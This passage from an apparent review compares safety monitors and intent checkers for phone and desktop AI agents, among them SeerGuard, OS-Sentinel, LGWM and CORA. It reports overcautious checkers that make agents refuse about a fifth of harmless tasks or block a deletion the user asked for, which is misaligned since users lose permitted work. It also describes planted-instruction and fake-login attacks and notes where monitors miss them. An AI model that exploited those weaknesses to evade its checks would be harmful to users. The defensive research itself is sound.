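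Wu and colleagues also describe a paradox in using a separate model to report the state to an agent. An unreliable model misleads the agent, and a reliable one might as well replace it. This is less of a problem for a checker, which can be useful without being better than the agent, as long as it makes different mistakes. The checker's task can also be easier, because reading the time in a form takes less judgment than choosing the next tap. But *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents' misreadings, describes an agent that did not notice that a text field was inactive, and a checker built on the same model could easily miss this too.

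### A map learned by exploration

Another option is to learn how an app works before the agent uses it. Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEngine*, do this for websites. Their system explores a site and represents it as a state machine:

M = (S, O, T), where T: S × O → S

S is the set of states, O is the set of operations, and the transition function T gives the state that each operation leads to. On a forum site, one state is a page listing posts. The operation "open the *k*-th post" leads from there to the state for a single post.

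ActionEngine merges pages with the same structure into one state, so a large shop doesn't need a separate state for each product. It describes a page by its groups of elements, such as a navigation bar, a filter and a list of posts. Two forums with the same groups share a state, even if their posts are different. The map stores instructions for finding the posts instead of the posts themselves, so the agent reads the current ones.

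A language model builds the map in four stages:

1. It explores the site, following all the navigation links but only a sample of the links to individual items.
2. It defines the operations available in each state.
3. It tries the site's features to learn details that the page does not show, such as whether a search requires an exact match.
4. It tests the operations on the live site and repairs those that fail.

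Exploring four test sites to build the first maps took 36 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes per site and cost $11.60 to $37.20. The agent completed 73.1 per cent of 655 tasks with these maps, and 91.2 per cent after Zhong and colleagues had the system run practice tasks and repair the maps. On GitLab, the completion rate rose from 55 to 89 per cent. Most repairs corrected existing operations, for example by fixing the instructions for finding a button or adding a wait while a page updated. A map built from exploration alone can therefore cover the right pages and still contain many mistakes.

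ActionEngine uses its map to plan and carry out tasks, not to check intent. But a checker could use such a map to look up where "Continue" leads, which would help with the forward assessment problem. It could also follow the map's instructions to read a value from a fixed place on the page, without using a model to interpret a screenshot.

But merging can remove a difference the checker needs. In the coffee order, the payment page has the same structure whether the beans are going to the office or to the user's home, so both cases become one state. The transition function also gives only one destination for each operation in a state, whereas a tap on "Reserve" may lead to a confirmation or a rejection. Exploring a live app is also risky, because the only sure way to learn what "Pay" does is to tap it and make a real payment.

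### Rules recovered from recordings

In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1,570 recordings of people successfully completing tasks in 50 apps. Language models combine each app's recordings into a description of how the app behaves, and the system turns this description into a simulated copy for training agents. Trace2World wasn't built as an intent checker either, but its descriptions contain more of what a checker needs.

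Trace2World separates business state, such as the chosen city or the contents of a basket, from view state, such as the current page, an open pop-up or the scroll position. If one recording shows a home page for Xi'an and another shows it for Beijing, Trace2World infers a single page and a `city` variable with two possible values.

Trace2World describes each action with a rule, which in simplified form is:

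(page, control, action, guard) ↦ (values read, values written, next page, visible result)

The guard is a condition on the app's state, so the same button can have different effects in different states. The "values written" are what one of VSA's triggers would report before an action. If recordings show conflicting effects and no observed condition explains the difference, Trace2World leaves that behaviour out of the simulation. A checker could return "unknown" in that case.

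Wang and colleagues use the Chinese services app Meituan to show why the exact effect of each tap matters. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation without changing the setting yet. In a copy they built with a rival method, the same tap switched the setting off at once. The copy still passed a test of the final value, because the setting ended up off either way. A checker that relied on this copy would wrongly treat the tap on "Disable quick pay" as the critical one, instead of the tap that confirms it.

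On 200 recorded tasks from ten apps, Trace2World's copies reproduced 91.1 per cent faithfully, compared with 59.8 per cent for the best alternative. A language model judged the results, and human reviewers agreed with 90.2 per cent of its judgments. When Wang and colleagues had the system check its own work during construction, instead of comparing the copies with the original recordings, the figure fell to 79.1 per cent. An inferred description of an app therefore needs testing against the real app, since tests based on the same description can repeat its mistakes.

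These figures apply only to behaviour that people had recorded. Some recordings include errors that people corrected, but all of them end in success, so they probably contain little about what happens after a serious mistake, which is what a checker most needs to predict. The description also covers only how an app behaves in general, so a checker would still have to get current values, such as the contents of a user's basket, from the phone.

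### Functions that apps publish for agents

Apps can also let agents call their functions directly. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes how this works on Android 16 and later. A developer marks a function as available to agents, a software library generates a description of it, and Android adds it to an index. An assistant such as Gemini can then find the function and call it. In shortened form, one of Google's examples is:

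```
createCalendarEvent(title: String, startDateTime: LocalDateTime): Event
```

When an agent calls a function that creates an event, a checker could compare the title and time in the call with the user's request before the function runs, without having to interpret a tap. The function returns the created event, which the checker could then compare with the request. Android also has standard error types that let an app explain why a call failed.

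Typed values are useful only if they contain the details that matter. Another of Google's examples creates a playlist from a single piece of text, such as "top jazz albums from 2026". A checker could confirm that the text matches the request but couldn't tell which songs the app would choose.

The declaration also does not specify a function's full effects or the conditions for using it in a form that a program can check. In one example, a new task must have a title, content or both. This condition appears in a comment for the agent and in the function's code, but the types allow both to be missing. Developers can describe further constraints in the app's metadata to guide agents, but the declaration would not show that a booking function also signs the user up for a newsletter.

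Apple's equivalent is App Intents. Developers declare actions as "intents" and types of data, such as songs or photos, as "entities", according to Apple's *App Intents*. Apple supplies templates with the expected parameters for common kinds of app, such as music and email, according to *Getting started with the App Intents framework*. If many apps used the same template, a checker could apply one set of predicates to all of them. Developers can also link on-screen content to an entity so that Siri can identify the item the user is looking at.

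Apple's system provides somewhat more information about effects. *App Intents updates* lists additions from June 2026 that let developers supply code to reverse an action and mark data as shared or public, so that the system asks for confirmation before a destructive or sensitive action on that data. This could help a checker decide which actions need the most care. But the ability to undo an action does not show everything the action changes, so a checker could not use it to confirm that a flight booking had stayed the same.

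Developers have a stronger incentive to publish functions than to write VSA's triggers, because the functions let people use their apps through Gemini or Siri. Google also offers instructions that help AI coding agents find suitable features in an app and write the functions. Coding agents could presumably write VSA's triggers too, which would reduce the work for developers.

Android lets only authorised system assistants discover and call other apps' functions, so an independent developer's checker cannot access them. To make functions available to Gemini, developers must currently join a developer preview and submit their app to Google. A direct call may also bypass the buttons that VSA's triggers are attached to. The checker would then have to examine the call itself, probably with help from the phone's operating system.

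### Tools that read saved state

An agent with deep enough access to the phone can also read an app's saved data without help from the app's developers. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) presents DroidTool, in which language models write small programs that read and change apps' databases, files and settings. The system tests related programs together. For example, it creates a calendar entry with one program, looks for it with a second and deletes it with a third.

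Of 121 proposed tools, 113 passed their tests. In use, 90.2 per cent of calls ran without an error, though some of these may still have returned wrong results. Agents with the tools completed 79.2 per cent of 335 tasks, compared with 74.7 per cent for agents that used only the screen, and needed about a fifth fewer steps.

DroidTool is meant to help agents finish tasks, but its reading tools would also suit a checker well. A checker could copy the calendar's database before a task and compare the copy with the database afterwards, which would reveal a deleted appointment even if no screen in the task had displayed it. This would be a practical way to test preservation conditions, although it would detect damage only after it had happened.

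The tools still depend on people to document where each app stores its data and in what form. They also use Android's debugging interface, which an ordinary installed app cannot rely on. For one of their three sets of tasks, Lee, Jin and Lee left out Instagram and Walmart because remote servers control those apps. A restaurant booking would often have the same problem. The tools that change data also create a new risk, because an agent that writes directly to a database never taps the button that would trigger VSA's check.

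### Who must be trusted

Every route relies on a correct translation of the user's request. The table lists whom else the user has to trust.

| Source of state | Who must be trusted | What they must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' triggers, as in VSA | The app's developer | Declaring the relevant facts and reporting them truthfully before each action |
| Framework state | The framework's maker and whoever connects its variables to predicates | Passing on current values and giving them the right meaning |
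| Screens read by a model | The model's provider and the app's developer | Reading the values correctly, and showing the relevant facts on the screen |
| A map like ActionEngine's | Whoever runs the exploration, and the provider of the model it uses | Finding the relevant operations and keeping the map up to date |
| Rules like Trace2World's | The people who record the tasks, and the providers of the models that combine the recordings | Covering the relevant behaviour and inferring its effects correctly |
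| Published functions | The app's developer and the maker of the operating system | Making functions do only what they declare, and giving the checker access to calls |
| Tools like DroidTool's | The people who document the app's storage, and the provider of the model that writes the tools | Finding the right records and interpreting them correctly |

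## How do logical checks compare with checks by trained models?

VSA needs rules that match the request and reports that match the app. A checker built on a trained model can work without either. It reads the screen and the proposed action, sometimes with the request, and gives a verdict directly.

A trained model can check actions in any app the agent can open, including apps whose developers will never write a trigger, and nobody has to foresee which facts will matter. It can also use context that no developer would declare. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that opened an app called PhotoNote and found a planted instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. When the agent tried to open a stock-trading app, the checker stopped it. VSA would probably have let the agent open the app, because rules for reading a post would not mention shares.

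A checker without a specification also avoids translation errors, and it can improve whenever its underlying model does. In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a login page was a plausible result of the previous tap. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.995 out of 1, while three people averaged 0.958 on a smaller sample. VSA's large lead over reflection was measured with GPT-4o and may be smaller with models like Gemini 3.7 Flash.

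Many trained checkers test whether an action is safe or normal, which only partly overlaps with whether the user asked for it. For example, checking that a login page looks plausible does not show that a booking is correct.

### Fixed tests joined to a judge

OS-Sentinel sounds closest to VSA, because Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Sentinel*, call one of its two parts a "formal verifier". This part runs three fixed tests:

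- It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from the size, owner and modification time of system files. If the hash changes between two steps, it flags the step.
- It searches the text on the screen for sensitive terms, such as "passport" or "recovery phrase".
- It looks for text with a telling pattern, such as a 16-digit card number with a valid checksum.

OS-Sentinel has two parts. One raises a flag if a hash changes, or if matches in the text push a risk score to its threshold. The other is a vision-language model that judges the screens and actions for risks such as privacy violations and destructive operations. In the standard "strict" mode, OS-Sentinel flags a run if either part does.

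The hashes can reveal changes that never appear on the screen. In one recorded run, a system file changed while the app looked normal, and the hash test detected it. But the formal verifier does not take the user's request into account. When a user asked an agent to clear an app's cache to free up space, OS-Sentinel flagged the deletion as destructive. The verifier would also have no basis for treating a restaurant booking at 19:30 differently from one at 18:30. The vision-language judge cannot check this either, because its prompts contain the screens and actions but not the request.

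OS-Sentinel's tests are therefore exact, but they enforce the same general safety rules for every user. They also mostly check actions after they happen. Comparing hashes requires the files as they are after the action, and the judge's prompt for a single step includes the next screen.

Sun and colleagues tested OS-Sentinel on MobileRisk, their set of 204 recorded runs. Half are safe and half unsafe, and 51 of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones. The table gives some of the results for whole runs.

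| Checker | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from an earlier benchmark | 54.5 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| OS-Sentinel with GPT-4o | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 60.2 | 57.1 |
| OS-Sentinel with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | **71.7** | **73.0** |

These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a checker that flagged every run would score 66.7 on a set that is half unsafe. Sun and colleagues tried six models in OS-Sentinel, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly beat that figure. With GPT-4o, adding the fixed tests did not change accuracy, because extra false alarms offset the extra unsafe runs it caught.

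The fixed tests and the judge mostly flag different runs. When Sun and colleagues required both to agree, F1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.2 to 52.8. OS-Sentinel also did poorly at finding the step where a run first became unsafe, scoring at most 31.4 out of 100. That matters for a live safeguard, which has to stop a particular step.

### Forecasting what an action will do

SeerGuard trains a model to predict the effects of actions before they run. The model first screens the request and refuses it if it is openly malicious. Before each action, the model receives the screenshot and the proposed action, describes the likely next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe with a reason. An "unsafe" label ends the task. Each check takes about 1.7 seconds.

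The forecasts are useful but often wrong. The model answered 76.2 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 83.2 per cent for people. Guessing would be right about half the time.

Even a correct forecast doesn't show whether the user wants the result. SeerGuard's model does not receive the user's request when it checks an action, so a purchase the user ordered can look the same as an unwanted one. In one of its training examples, the task is "Open the Amazon app and buy a white T-shirt". The agent clicks the checkout button, which leads to the payment page, and this is labelled unsafe as an unauthorised payment. VSA would instead compare the item with the request.

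Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on MobileSafetyBench, a set of 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They mainly report scores that combine several error rates with different weights. The individual rates below are calculated from those scores, with the figure without SeerGuard first.

| Agent's model | High-risk tasks carried out | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
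| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the high-risk tasks that the agents would otherwise have carried out. But it also stopped the GPT-5.1 agent from completing 27 of the 92 low-risk tasks that it could otherwise complete. Few people would keep using a phone agent that refused a fifth of their harmless requests, though Yu and colleagues describe this loss of usefulness as relatively small.

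### Comparing the predicted screen with the real one

If a model describes the next screen in words, another model has to judge whether the real screen fits the description. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with LGWM, which predicts the screen as a set of vectors. An encoder turns the current screen into vectors, and a second network uses these and the action to predict the vectors ẑ for the next screen. After the action, the encoder turns the real next screen into vectors z. The mismatch score is

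q = 1 − cos(ẑ, z)

A score near 0 means the screen is close to what LGWM predicted. The model learned from 1.85 million recorded screen changes, without labels for safe or unsafe behaviour. One check takes about 17 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip.

Zhang and colleagues tested with 222 screens that ask for login details. Each screen appears once after the action that led to it, such as a tap on "Sign in", and once after an unrelated action, such as a tap on "View order". The two copies are identical, so a checker that uses only the final screen can do no better than chance.

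The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked case gets a higher score than a legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Checker | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a prompt | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with a prompt | 0.988 |
| LGWM | 0.987 |
| SeerGuard's model | 0.882 |

LGWM's main advantage over the best prompted models is speed. Zhang and colleagues suggest running LGWM on every step and calling a larger model only when it flags something.

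The test may be easier than a real attack, because each false login page came from an unrelated recording. An attacker could design a page to suit the app, and Zhang and colleagues have not measured how hard it would be to fool LGWM with such a page.

A large mismatch is evidence that the app did something unusual after the action. It says little about the user's intent, because the request is not part of the calculation. In the restaurant task, all four combinations are possible:

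| | Result fits the request | Result does not fit the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen matches the prediction** | The agent selects 18:00, and the form shows 18:00 | The agent selects 19:30, and the form shows 19:30 |
| **Screen differs from the prediction** | The agent selects 18:00, and a notification covers the form | The agent taps "View menu", and a false login page opens |

LGWM would probably accept the mistaken selection of 19:30, because the form behaved normally. VSA would catch that mistake but has no general way to recognise the fake login page, which LGWM might flag.

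The size of the mismatch does not show whether a surprise is harmful. When Zhang and colleagues used it to separate hijacked screens from harmless surprises, the AUC was 0.513, about the same as guessing. A small classifier they trained on labelled examples reached 0.953 by using the direction of the difference between the vectors. Prompted models scored between 0.512 and 0.614, but their prompt asked whether the screen change was consistent with the action. They might do better if asked about harm.

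LGWM checks an agent's actions after they happen, so it could stop the agent from typing a password into a false login page but could not prevent a payment.

### A threshold on the probability of "no"

A language model that answers "yes" or "no" also assigns a probability to each answer. A checker can use these probabilities to block a step only when the model is confident enough that the step is wrong. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* for an agent that turns recurring desktop tasks into reusable programs. Before each step that changes something, a vision-language model answers whether the step should run now, based on the task, the step itself, the reason for it, the current screen and the steps already completed.

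The checker adds up the probabilities of the different ways to write each answer, such as "no", "No" and "N", and calculates

p_no = P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The check blocks the step if p_no reaches a threshold θ. Suppose the forms of "no" have a total probability of 0.60 and the forms of "yes" 0.20. Then p_no is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.78, the step runs even though "no" is the more likely answer.

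To set the threshold, Suh and colleagues test the checker on a separate set of runs without letting it block anything. They then choose the lowest θ that would have interrupted no more than an agreed share of the successful runs. This limits false alarms but not misses. Suh and colleagues consider an interruption worse than a missed error in routine work, as long as other safeguards cover dangerous actions. For a payment, a missed error would normally be worse.

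They tested two models with the threshold at 0.78.

| Checking model | Correct runs wrongly blocked | Wrong steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 (25%) |

The same threshold made one model lenient and the other strict, so each model needs its own calibration. The miss rates are uncertain because there were only 24 wrong steps, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the stricter model's rate runs from about 10 to 47 per cent.

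The wrong steps came from starting correct programs in unexpected conditions, such as with a dialog box in the way. The test therefore measures whether a step suits the current screen, and a program that carried out the wrong request could still pass if its steps suited the screen. The step also runs if the model's response contains neither "yes" nor "no", a default that suits routine office work better than banking.

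### A limit on harmful steps

*CORA* uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that gives guarantees about future runs under certain conditions, which calibration on past runs alone does not. A trained model called the Guardian gives each proposed step a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen, recent steps and the action. CORA runs the step if *s* is no higher than a threshold τ. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user, making the agent reconsider, or stopping.

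CORA sets τ using *n* steps that people or a model have labelled as harmful or harmless. For each step *i*, let Lᵢ(τ) be 1 if the step is harmful and would run at threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The user chooses a harm budget α, and CORA picks the highest threshold that satisfies

[L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

For the next step, the method then guarantees that

E[Lₙ₊₁(τ)] ≤ α

where E is the expected value. The extra 1 in the first formula allows for the worst case, in which the next step is harmful and runs.

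The guarantee assumes that the steps are exchangeable, meaning that the next step was equally likely to appear anywhere among the calibration steps. The next step is then no more likely than the others to be harmful and get through. With a budget of 1 per cent and 999 calibration steps, the chosen threshold can let through at most nine harmful ones. With the same budget and fewer than 99 calibration steps, no threshold satisfies the formula.

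The bound applies to the share of all proposed steps that are both harmful and executed. *CORA* also describes it as a limit on the share of executed steps that are harmful, which is a stronger claim. If an agent proposes 1,000 steps and CORA executes 50, including 10 harmful ones, this meets a 1 per cent budget even though a fifth of the executed steps were harmful.

The guarantee can also be too weak to help a good agent. If only 0.5 per cent of the agent's proposed steps are harmful, running every step already meets a 1 per cent budget. That budget allows an average of 0.2 harmful steps in a 20-step task, so up to one task in five could contain a harmful step. A budget of 0.01 per cent would offer real protection, but CORA would need at least 9,999 labelled steps to set the threshold.

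On a phone, future steps may differ from the calibration steps because apps change, users install new ones, and attackers adapt. CORA can give more weight to calibration steps from apps that are common in actual use, but the researchers do not claim this fully restores the guarantee. Weighting also cannot help with an app that has no calibration steps.

In one test with a 5 per cent harm budget, CORA ran about 90 per cent of 1,075 steps, and 2.42 per cent of all steps were both harmful and executed. In a related test with the same threshold, the harm rate was slightly over budget at 5.67 per cent. CORA ran 93 per cent of the steps that time, so its second model may have released some that the threshold had held back. The guarantee covers only the threshold, so it would not apply to those steps.

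The researchers also tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks, including malicious requests, planted instructions and situations where an agent could easily make a damaging mistake. The rate of harmful executed steps was 4.37 per cent, compared with 3.58 per cent for the agent AutoGLM on its own. But CORA ran 80 per cent of the steps and AutoGLM only 44 per cent. Among the steps that ran, harm was somewhat less common with CORA, at 5.3 per cent against 6.4 per cent. The paper calls the 80 per cent figure a "goal achievement rate", although its formula counts executed steps, not completed tasks. On harmless tasks, the success rate was eight out of 20 with CORA and six out of 20 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

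### Results on the same runs

OS-Sentinel, SeerGuard's model and CORA all have results on MobileRisk, which makes them easier to compare. Yu and colleagues tested the first two and GPT-5.1. The false-alarm rates for their tests can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Checker | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Sentinel with Qwen3-VL | 81% | 53% | 64% |
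| SeerGuard's model | 79% | 40% | 70% |
| CORA | 76% | 54% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 59% | 24% | 68% |

These false-alarm rates are too high for everyday use. If 5 per cent of an agent's runs were unsafe, only about one in eleven of the runs that SeerGuard's model flagged would be unsafe.

VSA had much lower false-alarm rates, but in a more favourable test that used hand-prepared state reports and created mismatches by altering requests. The checkers in the table had to recognise many kinds of danger, and even human annotators sometimes disagreed about which runs were unsafe. None of these research teams tested VSA on their own tasks, so the results do not show which approach would prevent more mistakes in ordinary use.

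### What each checker guarantees

The table compares VSA with the trained checkers. DeAction judges each action against the request without a fixed threshold, and its entry under "Guarantee" would be the same as SeerGuard's.

| Checker | Guarantee | Main assumption | Needed from the app | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSA | The reported values satisfy the written rules before a flagged critical action runs | The rules match the request, the reports are true, and the agent flags critical actions | Declared states and triggers | It passes a side effect that no rule mentions |
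| OS-Sentinel | The fixed tests detect listed text and changes to the monitored file data; the judge has no guarantee | The tests and the judge cover the important dangers | Screenshots or the accessibility tree, and Android system traces | It flags a deletion the user requested |
| SeerGuard | None | The model predicts the effect correctly and labels it as the user would | A screenshot | It refuses a purchase the user requested |
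| LGWM | None | Normal behaviour resembles the recorded screen changes | Screenshots before and after the action | It passes a wrong choice that has a normal result |
| Suh and colleagues' checker | False alarms stay within a chosen limit on the calibration runs | Future runs resemble those runs | A screenshot, the accessibility tree or both | It passes a wrong step because the model is not confident enough to block it |
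| CORA | The expected share of steps that are both harmful and executed stays within a budget | Future steps are exchangeable with the calibration steps, and the harm labels are right | A screenshot, and the accessibility tree if available | Harm exceeds the budget after apps or attacks change |
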